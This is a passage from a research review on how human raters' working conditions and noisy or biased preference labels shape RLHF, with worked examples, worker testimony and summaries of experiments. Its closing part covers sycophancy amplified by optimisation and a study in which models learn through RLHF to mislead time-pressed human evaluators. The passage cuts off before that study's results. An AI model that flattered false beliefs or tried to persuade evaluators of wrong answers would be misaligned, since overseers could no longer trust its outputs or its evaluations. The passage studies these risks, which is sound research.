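Moderators interviewed for *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) described becoming cynical, detached and desensitised. Someone who has seen thousands of abusive posts may stop seeing milder ones as breaking a rule. The falling rates in Beck's study fit this explanation and boredom equally well, and 50 tweets are very few compared with what a moderator reviews on the job.

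Trauma could also have the opposite effect. Constant alertness to danger is a symptom of PTSD, and it might lead reviewers to see threats in harmless posts and remove them. This is only a hypothesis, because none of these studies compares the labels of reviewers with and without the symptom.

If strain makes some reviewers more lenient and others stricter, a team's average removal rate might stay the same even as its members disagree more often about which posts to remove. A manager would have to give several reviewers the same posts to notice the disagreement.

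### Beliefs changed by repetition

The strongest experiments with professional moderators concern the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Some former moderators have told journalists that their work gradually led them to doubt aspects of the Holocaust. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single exposure to a claim could measurably affect moderators' belief in it.

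In the first experiment, 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. That is a difference of 3.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 7.1%, which is the figure the paper gives. The difference was similar for true and false headlines.

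A second experiment, with 239 moderators, included a group who rated the headlines' accuracy the first time they saw them. In this group, repetition did not make false headlines more believable. Moderators who check claims for accuracy as part of their job may therefore already be better protected from this effect than those who check the same posts only for nudity or insults.

Many experiments outside moderation have also found the effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, the average effect was 0.34 standard deviations when researchers warned people beforehand that some statements might be false and 0.44 when they did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. A general warning may therefore help less than making people judge each claim.

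Lin and colleagues show that exposure can change moderators' judgments, but their experiment neither involved distress nor measured it. The moderators also judged whether headlines were true, without applying a platform's policy. A moderator could believe a false claim and still remove it because the policy requires it. For AI raters, the obvious risk is that a familiar falsehood might seem correct when they compare the accuracy of answers. None of these studies tested this with preference labels.

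### Staff turnover

Strain could also worsen decisions by driving out experienced people. Spence and DeMarco cite research in which burnout led volunteer moderators to quit. If new moderators make more mistakes, a team with high turnover will be less accurate even if no individual's judgment gets worse. The Reddit logs slightly support the idea that new moderators make more mistakes, since moderators who reversed a colleague tended to have served longer, though they were not necessarily right. The logs do not show whether strain caused anyone to leave.

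Turnover can also bias the surveys. People who found the work unbearable may have quit before the survey, so a survey of current staff could understate the harm. Such a survey could also make long service look harmless, because those who stay may have been the least affected from the start.

### Linking distress to accuracy

No published study appears to link reviewers' measured distress to the accuracy of their labels. The surveys and clinical interviews are the only studies here that measure distress, and they don't measure judgment. Changes in judgment were studied separately, in the research on order effects and the repetition experiments.

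McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, came close to testing whether distressed reviewers miss more violations. They had 202 online workers decide whether each of 32 images broke rules based on Facebook's. They measured anxiety and mood before and after, and counted intrusive thoughts about the images. At least 95% of people in earlier studies had agreed that 16 of the images were violations, so each person's misses on those images could be counted. However, the researchers were testing a coping technique, and their outcomes were about distress. Their data are public, so someone could check whether the people who became most anxious also missed the most violations. But people would miss few violations this clear, and one session cannot reproduce months in the job.

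Comparing accuracy between two working conditions would not be enough to detect a difference in strain either. In *HateBuffer* (2025), 80 people did a simulated moderation task in which software softened the wording of hateful posts for some of them. Those who saw the softened text rated posts as less severe and caught slightly more of the hateful ones, but their emotions and fatigue did not improve.

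A better study would recruit volunteers who already work as reviewers. They would alternate between two weeks on a queue with graphic material and two weeks on an equally difficult queue without it, in random order, with the same targets and pay. Both queues would contain the same kinds of hidden, non-graphic test posts, for which specialists had set the correct answers in advance. If reviewers made more mistakes on the test posts during the graphic weeks, the graphic material would be the likely cause.

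The researchers would also measure distress before the study and every week during it, to see whether accuracy fell most in the people whose distress rose most. Employers should not see the distress scores, because reviewers who feared for their jobs might hide their symptoms. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who worried about the confidentiality of wellbeing services were more distressed.

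Such a study need not be very large. If reviewers normally get 10% of test posts wrong and the graphic material raises this to 12%, about 3,800 test answers in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 reviewers, that is 38 test posts per reviewer in each condition, though more would be sensible because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

Counting two kinds of mistake separately would help show how strain was affecting people:

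| Possible cause | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More | More |
| Hurry | Depends on which action is quickest | Depends on which action is quickest |
| Desensitisation | More | Fewer |
| Alertness to threat | Fewer | More |
| Changed beliefs | More, for false claims seen before | Little change |
| Staff turnover | More, mainly among new staff | More, mainly among new staff |

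AI developers could run the same study with safety labels. For preference labels, they could instead repeat some pairs and see whether raters contradicted their earlier choices more often after weeks of reviewing disturbing material.

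## Worker accounts and documents on outsourced labelling

Platforms and AI developers publish little about how their contractors' staff work. Most of the evidence comes from the workers, with some support from company documents and legal complaints. These accounts describe several ways bad labels could arise, but they can't show how common such labels are, because people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer for interviews or surveys.

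### From company to vendor to worker

Facebook's policy team writes its rules, but most of its moderators work for other companies, known as vendors, which hire, train and supervise them. Barrett reported in 2020 that vendors moderated Facebook from more than 20 sites around the world. Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president who oversaw them, told him that "we don't drive the day-to-day activities of the reviewers". Chandra also said that using vendors is practical because they can find speakers of dozens of languages, keep reviews going day and night, and reassign staff quickly when a crisis causes a surge in reports.

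Valera Zaicev, who worked for the vendor CPL Resources in Dublin, reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics. For his first year he sat in Facebook's own building, with a target of 60 to 80 posts a day, and could consult Facebook employees who specialised in the region. His job then moved to a CPL building two miles away, and his target rose to 350. Over an eight-hour shift, that cut the average time per post from at least six minutes to less than 90 seconds. He said that his new supervisors did not know the region's slurs, political tensions or extremist groups, and that the quality of decisions fell. The workload and the access to experts changed together, so his account cannot show which contributed more to any decline.

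Moderators may also receive a rule without the reason for it. Christopher Gray, another CPL moderator, deleted an image of a baby lying limp with an adult's foot on its chest, which he took to show a violent death. An auditor disagreed, and the two argued at length over whether there was enough evidence that the baby was dead. The auditor prevailed and the image went back up. Someone who had helped write the rule could have told them whether it was meant to cover only deaths or also cruelty to a child, but the rule's writers worked for a different company.

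Gray was suing Facebook and CPL by the time Barrett's report appeared, and Zaicev was considering a lawsuit, so neither was a neutral witness. Barrett himself was arguing for an end to outsourcing. Facebook denied liability, and CPL declined to discuss its work for Facebook.

The chain of contractors can be longer in AI labelling. Google hires GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to supply raters. According to Communications Workers of America, GlobalLogic employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, so two companies may stand between a rater and Google. Highly paid experts also work through intermediaries. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor and Surge that supply lawyers, programmers and bankers to AI developers at rates of up to $150 an hour.

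Some raters do not know which company will use their labels. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, or for its competitors. Outlier gives clients and projects code names, such as Cabbage Patch, and one worker said it strictly forbids discussing who the clients might be. The reporters obtained an internal document that lists Google as a client. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that labellers often do not know what their labels are for.

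Developers have good reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but a rater may need to know what a product is for. With the lock question, full instructions might be the better answer for a general chatbot, while a housing association's helpline might prefer to recommend a locksmith. Raters who know only a code name have to guess the product's purpose, and if they guess differently, the developer will see disagreement that one sentence of explanation could have prevented.

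Workers also say they have little chance to question a decision. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. Managers often advised people in this position to raise their average by completing more good tasks instead of appealing. That may be sensible advice for the worker, but it leaves the disputed label uncorrected and the instructions no clearer.

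Some raters also say it is difficult to compare notes with each other. *The Guardian* interviewed ten Google raters who complained of working in silos, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Levario, who led a team of Google raters, told Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic had deleted posts about working conditions from its internal channels and discouraged staff from writing more. Those posts were not about how to rate answers, but people who are wary of speaking up may be slower to point out that an instruction makes no sense.

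### Sama and the shared workforce

Some companies supply both moderators and AI labellers. The clearest example is Sama, the contractor whose former moderators in Kenya are suing over their work for Facebook. Koebler (2026) describes Sama in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* as a data labelling company that has contracted with both Meta and OpenAI. Nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had worked as a labeller or moderator or knew someone who had. GIZ (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, treats labelling and moderation as parts of a single outsourced industry.

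Content moderation and AI training also overlap at other contractors. Tech Policy Press reports that people in Brazil checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, a company that also supplies AI raters, and that they had too little training for complex subjects such as politics and floods. Appen replied that it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offered its workers counselling. In *Behind the Face of AI* (Clara and B, 2026), two anonymous workers in France describe training AI for a large social media company through Outlier.

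This overlap makes it plausible that management practices from moderation carry over to AI labelling, since one employer can use the same recruiters, targets and pay for both. It does not show that the labels contain the same errors. Much of the Kenyan testimony concerns work very different from rating a chatbot's answers. Michael Geoffrey Asia, whom Koebler interviewed, spent eight hours a day describing what happened in each frame of pornographic videos. Ephantus Kanyugi told the news agency AFP that labellers had to zoom in on photographs of dead people and outline their wounds (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). Their accounts are better evidence about pay and psychological strain than about preference labels.

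### Time limits, pay and changing instructions

Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity ran the best-known survey of US data workers. They tested it on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. It drew 160 responses, and its percentages describe those respondents, not US data workers in general. Some of its headline findings also overstate the answers behind them. The survey's summary says that 87% of respondents were "regularly" given tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but this seems to include everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. The share who said it happened several times a week or more, 46%, is more informative.

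Time limits applied to 69% of respondents. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because the limit was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If the skipped items are the long or difficult ones, the finished dataset will contain fewer of them, or they will go to whoever is willing to rush them. The survey recorded what workers thought of the limits, but did not measure how long tasks took or how many labels were wrong.

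In an interview, one rater for the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, although a video could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Former Outlier workers described tasks that expired when the timer ran out, leaving them unpaid for the time they had spent. Outlier workers on different continents told AlgorithmWatch the same thing, though not about every project. Two separate investigations reported this practice, which is good evidence that it exists. Measuring how often it happens would require Outlier's records of expired tasks or answers from a random sample of its workers.

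Companies sometimes dispute workers' accounts. Gray said CPL set daily plans based on 30 to 60 seconds per post, or 600 to 800 posts a shift. Facebook said its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as long as they needed. Both could be partly true if team leaders set targets that Facebook did not regard as quotas.

A rater with too little time to check two answers might choose the one that looks better at a glance, perhaps because it is longer or more neatly formatted. If many raters do this, their errors will be systematic. This is an inference from the working conditions, because none of the workers' accounts measures which shortcuts raters take.

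Pay per task creates similar pressure without a timer. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data for five platforms from her home in Colombia, told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. At 25 cents, a worker who spends one minute on each task makes $15 an hour, while a more careful worker who spends three minutes makes $5, unless the platform notices and rewards better labels. Scale AI told AFP that it states its pay bands clearly and matches or exceeds the minimum wage in the countries where it operates.

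Workers may also have to learn the instructions in their own time. John, a British doctoral student who worked for Outlier, did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months, by his own count. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of unpaid work but did not answer its specific questions. In the US survey, 26% of all respondents and 56% of independent contractors said they were not paid for training. Workers who are not paid to read a long policy have a financial reason to learn just enough to pass the entry test.

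Instructions can change before raters have learned them. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The complaint fits Lambert's account of early batches being discarded. As with the changing subreddit rules, labels made under different versions of the instructions may conflict even when no rater has made a mistake.

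According to Communications Workers of America, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised AI answers if they lacked the necessary expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. The union describes the policy but does not reproduce it. Under the new policy, a rater without medical training might compare two answers about chemotherapy on clarity and tone and miss a wrong dose. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* mentions a rater who had to work on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster.

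### The incentive to match the auditor

Facebook generally set a goal of 98% accuracy for its moderation sites, according to Barrett. The vendor's auditors decided what counted as accurate, and a moderator who removed the right post but chose the wrong reason from a long menu also lost points. Gray and another moderator, Sean Burke, said they lost their jobs when their scores fell to the mid-90s. In the US survey, a GlobalLogic rater said raters had to reach 97%, using guidance that did not cover many of the answers they saw.

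Scoring raters by how often they match an auditor can reward them for predicting the auditor instead of giving their own judgment. Suppose a rater thinks answer B is right but expects 70% of auditors to mark A. If each match pays $1, the rater earns an average of 70 cents by choosing A and 30 cents by choosing B.

Such cases can have a large effect on a rater's score even if they are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of the rater's decisions. Ninety are clear, and the rater matches the auditor on all of them. The other ten are like the example above. The rater's expected score is 97% if they choose A each time, but 93% if they choose B each time, which is low enough to endanger their job.

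Now suppose that 100 raters judge the same pair of answers. Sixty prefer A and 40 prefer B, but all of them expect most auditors to choose A:

| | Raters give their own view | Raters match the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels for A** | 60 | 100 |
| **Labels for B** | 40 | 0 |
| **Chance that two raters agree** | About 52% | 100% |

Agreement has risen from about 52% to 100%, but the developer no longer knows that 40 people preferred B. If B was the better answer, the data would not show it.

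The incentive to agree with auditors does no harm when the policy gives a clear answer and auditors apply it correctly, because the rater then scores best by giving the right answer. Deferring to the auditor can even improve a label if the rater was mistaken about B. The danger is greater when the auditors share a misreading of the policy or when the question has no settled answer, as with many preference labels.

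There is some reason to doubt auditors' first verdicts. Clifford Jeudy, who moderated Facebook for the vendor Cognizant in Florida, estimated that he got two-thirds of the errors auditors marked against him overturned by disputing them, though some auditors may have given in because he persisted. The dismissals and scores in these accounts also rest on testimony. Moderators or raters may respond to the incentive to match auditors by choosing labels they think are wrong, but this is an inference. Testing it would require asking them separately for their own view and their prediction of the auditor's answer.

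### Monitoring and the fear of losing access

Freelance raters can lose their income without being formally dismissed. In the US survey, 31% of respondents said a platform or vendor had suspended them, and most of those received no pay while suspended. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months for supposedly breaking community guidelines. Customer support sent what looked like an automated reply, and the worker got back in only because a manager intervened. The worker concluded that software had flagged them for no good reason, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to verify.

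The European privacy group noyb announced on 27 October that it had filed five legal complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over the monitoring of Outlier's workers (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). It estimates that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers and accuses the company of tracking them invasively and forcing them to undergo biometric identity checks.

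EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint includes a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to several outside tracking services. The French complaint alleges that one such service logged cursor movements and typing. These details do not show whether tracking affects workers' labels. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It also said it needs such tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. Regulators have not found that Scale broke the law.

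Scale's own rules are better evidence of what workers have to fear. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examines an August 2026 notice about screen monitoring on some Outlier projects. The software can take a screenshot about once a minute, including other tabs and notifications. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Workers who refuse monitoring can stay on the platform but cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it.

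Monitoring may improve labels by catching people who cheat. It may also make them worse by discouraging honest raters from opening another page to check a fact, if they are unsure what the software will flag as suspicious. Neither the complaints nor the notice shows which effect is larger.

### Covert use of chatbots

Raters can cheat by having a chatbot do the judging. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes labellers who meet in secret WhatsApp groups and learn tricks such as using existing AI models to do their tasks. Some also keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one. This testimony is second-hand and does not show how many labels come from chatbots.

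Even so, raters' secret use of chatbots would undermine the usual checks. Suppose three raters each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the developer keeps only pairs on which all three agree. It will keep 52% of the pairs, and about 98% of the labels on them will be right. Now suppose all three secretly ask the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and gives each of them the same choice. The developer will keep every pair, but only 80% of the labels will be right. Judging by agreement alone, the developer would conclude that the raters had improved greatly.

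Raters who secretly use a chatbot do not necessarily produce worse labels, since a good chatbot may well be more accurate than a hurried person. But the developer would be paying for human judgment and unknowingly getting AI feedback. If the developer used those labels to test an AI judge, it might find excellent agreement because it was comparing one model with another. Screen monitoring could reveal a chatbot open in another tab, but it would miss one on the rater's phone.

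### Training their own replacements

Some raters believe they are teaching software to do their jobs. Business Standard (2025), summarising a *WIRED* investigation, reports that GlobalLogic raters feared this. It adds that internal documents suggest the company was training a Google AI system that could take over their work. In the US survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace them. Moderators are in a similar position, since Meta says it uses every reviewer's decision to train its software.

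The documents are better evidence than the workers' fears, but they do not show that automation caused GlobalLogic's 2025 layoffs. Many workers alleged that the layoffs were linked to complaints about pay and conditions. One rater, Andrew Lauzon, said that when he asked why, he heard only that the project was winding down.

Google disputes that these raters shape its models. According to Futurism, it told *The Guardian* that quality raters provide outside feedback that helps measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". This may be accurate for those raters. Google lists human preference data among its training material for Gemini, but that data could come from other people. Ratings used only for measurement can also affect a model indirectly if the company relies on them to decide which version to release.

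If GlobalLogic did use its raters' work to train an automated rater, the system could also have learned any shortcuts they took to meet a time limit.

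## Mathematical models and training experiments with faulty labels

Whether raters' shortcuts end up in the finished chatbot depends on how training handles wrong labels. Fairly simple mathematics suggests that training can tolerate many random mistakes but may magnify a smaller number that are all biased in the same direction. Experiments support the claim about random mistakes well. There is less evidence about shared mistakes, and researchers dispute one of the best-known studies.

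### Turning comparisons into scores

Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A depends only on the gap between A's score and B's:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

With a gap of 0, raters choose A half the time. With a gap of 1 they choose it 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2.20, 90% of the time. Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. If raters choose A with probability *p*, the gap that fits is:

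gap = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This only works if people's preferences fit on a single scale, and Lambert points out that they often don't. Preferences drift, depend on how someone frames the question, and can even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, but the formula is still useful for seeing what happens to mistakes.

### Random mistakes

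Suppose raters press the wrong button at random on a share *e* of pairs. A label for A can then come from someone who prefers A and records it correctly, or from someone who prefers B and slips:

observed chance of A = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If raters really prefer A 90% of the time and *e* is 20%, the observed figure is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. The reward model learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20:

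| True preference for A | True gap | Observed with 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

A still scores higher than B in every row, and this holds for any *e* below 50%. At 50%, the labels contain no information.

Flipped labels shrink strong preferences the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, the observed preference can't exceed 80%, so the learned reward gap between two answers can't exceed 1.39. The reward model can then barely distinguish a 90% preference from a 99% one, which could matter if the 99% pair includes a dangerous answer and the 90% pair only a clumsy one.

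Flips also make labels less informative. At a flip rate of *e*, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels to detect a slight preference as it would without flips. That is nearly 3 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

A constant flip rate is a simplification, since people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models a rate that depends on the pair. Suppose raters flip 15% of labels on most pairs but 65% on the hardest tenth. The average is still 20%, but on the hardest pairs the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), real inconsistency is also biased in particular directions.

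### Majority votes and shared mistakes

If three raters are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority vote among them is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

Now suppose all three share one misreading of the instructions, which gives them the wrong answer on the same 20% of pairs. The majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Real raters are probably somewhere in between, with some errors in common and some of their own:

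| Errors of raters who are each wrong 20% of the time | Majority of three wrong | Majority of very many wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10.4% | Almost never |
| Half shared, half independent | 13.1% | 10% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% |

If half of the errors are shared, hiring more raters can never bring the error rate below 10%. Rewriting the instruction they misread might.

Besides instructions, raters' beliefs about an AI's abilities may also lead them to make the same errors. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people's preferences depend on how capable they think an AI agent is. A rater who trusts a self-driving car might prefer a short route along a cliff edge, while one who doubts it might prefer a longer, safer road. In a human study, simple prompts that changed people's beliefs about an agent's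 abilities also changed their preferences. A developer that overstates a model's abilities in its instructions to raters could therefore shift all their preferences in the same direction.

Working conditions could also do this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a workforce of 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, each cluster sharing an employer and a workload. With a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same cluster, the standard survey formula gives:

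effective number of raters = 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

Correlation by itself makes the average less certain but does not shift it in a particular direction, as a bias would. In another of their examples, raters make a fifth of the labels under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose an effusively comforting answer. This raises the overall preference for that answer from 50% to 53%, and the learned gap from 0 to 0.12.

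All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF raters, and they present the effect of strain on preference labels as a hypothesis to test.

### Divided raters and unsure raters

A reward model can also lose information when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer full lock-picking instructions and 40% always prefer the advice to call a locksmith. The developer sees that 60% of the labels favor the instructions, and the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers.

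Now suppose that every rater is only 60% sure that the instructions are better. Again, 60% of the labels favor the instructions and the gap is 0.41. The result would be the same if every rater preferred the instructions but flipped 40% of the labels by accident.

Developers should respond differently to these three situations. If two groups are each sure of opposing answers, a chatbot that always gives the instructions will consistently disappoint 40% of people, so it might be better to ask what the user wants. If everyone is unsure, either answer will do. If many labels are mistakes, the developer needs more careful labelling. Developers cannot tell from the scores which situation applies, but they could tell from a record of who gave each label, along with some repeat ratings.

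### How optimisation enlarges a bias

A gap of 0.41 looks small, but the last stage of RLHF can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalising the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result for two kinds of answer is:

new odds = old odds × exp(gap / λ)

Suppose users mention a false belief, and the chatbot originally agrees with them 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. Raters lean slightly towards agreement, choosing it over a correction in 60% of comparisons. To keep the example simple, all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another:

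| Penalty λ | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

If the penalty is weak enough, a 60% lean among raters towards answers that agree with false beliefs produces a chatbot that agrees with them 94% of the time. This can happen without any intent on the chatbot's part, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that raters wrongly favour.

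Random flips have a milder effect because they mainly shrink the gaps. A developer could partly compensate by lowering λ, so that smaller gaps have as much influence as before, but this would also amplify any bias that raters share.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimisation increases sycophancy, defined here as endorsing a user's false belief, exactly when agreeing answers tend to receive more of the extra weight that training gives to high scores. A majority of raters favouring agreement isn't always enough, because a few overwhelming preferences for a correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. The increase is also small where the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, since training has little to amplify.

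The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30% to 40% of questions, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average.

Next, they had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Both results match the theory, and choosing from more answers improved honesty on most questions.

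This experiment measured which answers reward models scored higher, not which answers raters preferred. A reward model might score agreement higher because raters preferred it, or because the model could not distinguish true answers from false ones. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. That makes raters a plausible source of the problem, though probably not the only one.

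There is also older evidence that optimising too hard against a flawed score does harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a 2022 experiment in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for what people wanted, and researchers trained a model against an imperfect copy of it. During training, the copy's scores kept rising after the gold model's had begun to fall.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

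The most direct way to study bad labels is to add them on purpose. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using a small language model that summarised posts and answered questions. They treated a larger reward model's choices as correct, corrupted a known share of them, and trained the small model directly on the resulting pairs. They then used the larger model to judge how often the trained model's outputs beat those of the untrained version.

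Up to a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but did harm at 50%. This roughly matches the flip formula's prediction. The paper's warning that 10 points of extra noise can reduce performance by 30 points therefore applies only to very noisy data.

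These models are tiny by current standards, but a newer experiment points the same way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of a preference dataset with random labels and tested the resulting reward models on a benchmark called RewardBench:

| Share of labels replaced | Overall accuracy | Safety | Harder chat comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 87.8% | 63.6% |
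| 75% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 48.0% | 44.1% |

About half of randomly assigned labels are correct by chance, so replacing 50% of labels with random ones makes only about 25% of all labels wrong. When 75% of labels were random, accuracy on the harder chat comparisons was close to guessing, while accuracy on safety was still 74%. Noisy labels seem to reduce accuracy less on clear-cut judgments than on subtle ones, at least on this benchmark.

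Nearly all such tests use mistakes with no common direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly flipping the labels on a fixed proportion of pairs as a standard protocol. Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar harm, but none of them represented a misreading that raters share. *Beyond Binary Preferences* includes a "systematic shift" in how raters used the scale, which hardly affected accuracy. If everyone marks "slightly better" as "much better", the preferred response is still the same.

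A more informative experiment would compare two datasets with the same number of wrong labels. Researchers would flip 10% of the labels at random in the first dataset. In the second, they would flip the same number, but only where a short, correct answer had beaten a long, wrong one. They would then train a chatbot on each dataset and check its answers against an independent key. The mathematics suggests that the second chatbot would do worse and write longer answers, but none of these studies tested that.

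Estimates of how many real labels are wrong can also hide whether the errors are random or systematic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences, are wrong. If those errors were all random flips, no reward model could be expected to match more than 61% of the labels held back for testing. Yet the *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes 68% to 75% as a good result for reward models in general. If reward models reach that range on HH-RLHF, either the 39% estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern a model can learn.

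### Training on people's own mistakes

Some researchers have compared real human labels with labels from a programmed reward, mostly in simulated movement tasks. These tasks are very different from chatbot conversations, but the programmed reward provides a fixed standard for judging the human labels.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained simulated figures to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of movements, and the researchers used the majority choice as the label. Figures trained on these human labels did about as well as figures trained on error-free ones until the last round of feedback, which came less than halfway through training. After that they did worse, averaging 61% of the ideal performance in the standing task, compared with 96% for figures trained on error-free labels.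 The gaps were smaller for walking (80% against 91%) and running (53% against 60%).

With 50 people voting on each pair, independent mistakes should mostly have cancelled out, so the shortfall suggests that people shared a difficulty or judged by a different standard from the programmed reward. For example, the figure that learned to "walk" from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground. Metcalf and colleagues also found that keeping only the pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully help, as one would expect if the errors were shared. They conclude that people became worse guides as the movements got closer to the goal. Raters comparing two very good answers might have the same problem.

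*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two sets of human preferences about a simulated hand manipulating a pen, people's choices contradicted the programmed reward 55% and 60% of the time. Random clicking would contradict it about 50% of the time. Unless the datasets are small enough for this to be chance, people must have been looking for something that the reward did not measure. The paper treats the contradictions as noise and tests its method by adding random mistakes, which may not resemble the contradictions in the data.

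Wrong answer keys cause related problems when software grades a model's work. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a claim that models learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong keys as from correct ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. When they removed these and trained on the rest, accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct keys.

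They also tested real human mistakes in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 items and corrected 372. Models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang's results suggest that random errors are not always milder. When they used random numbers as the answers to mathematics problems, the model became worse than it had been before training. Plausible wrong answers did not have this effect on the main measure of accuracy. A random number is almost never the right answer, whereas a random choice between two responses is right half the time. The tolerance for random mistakes in preference labels therefore does not carry over to answer keys.

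### Models that persuade evaluators

If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training might teach a model to be convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. In the other, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct.

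The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong:

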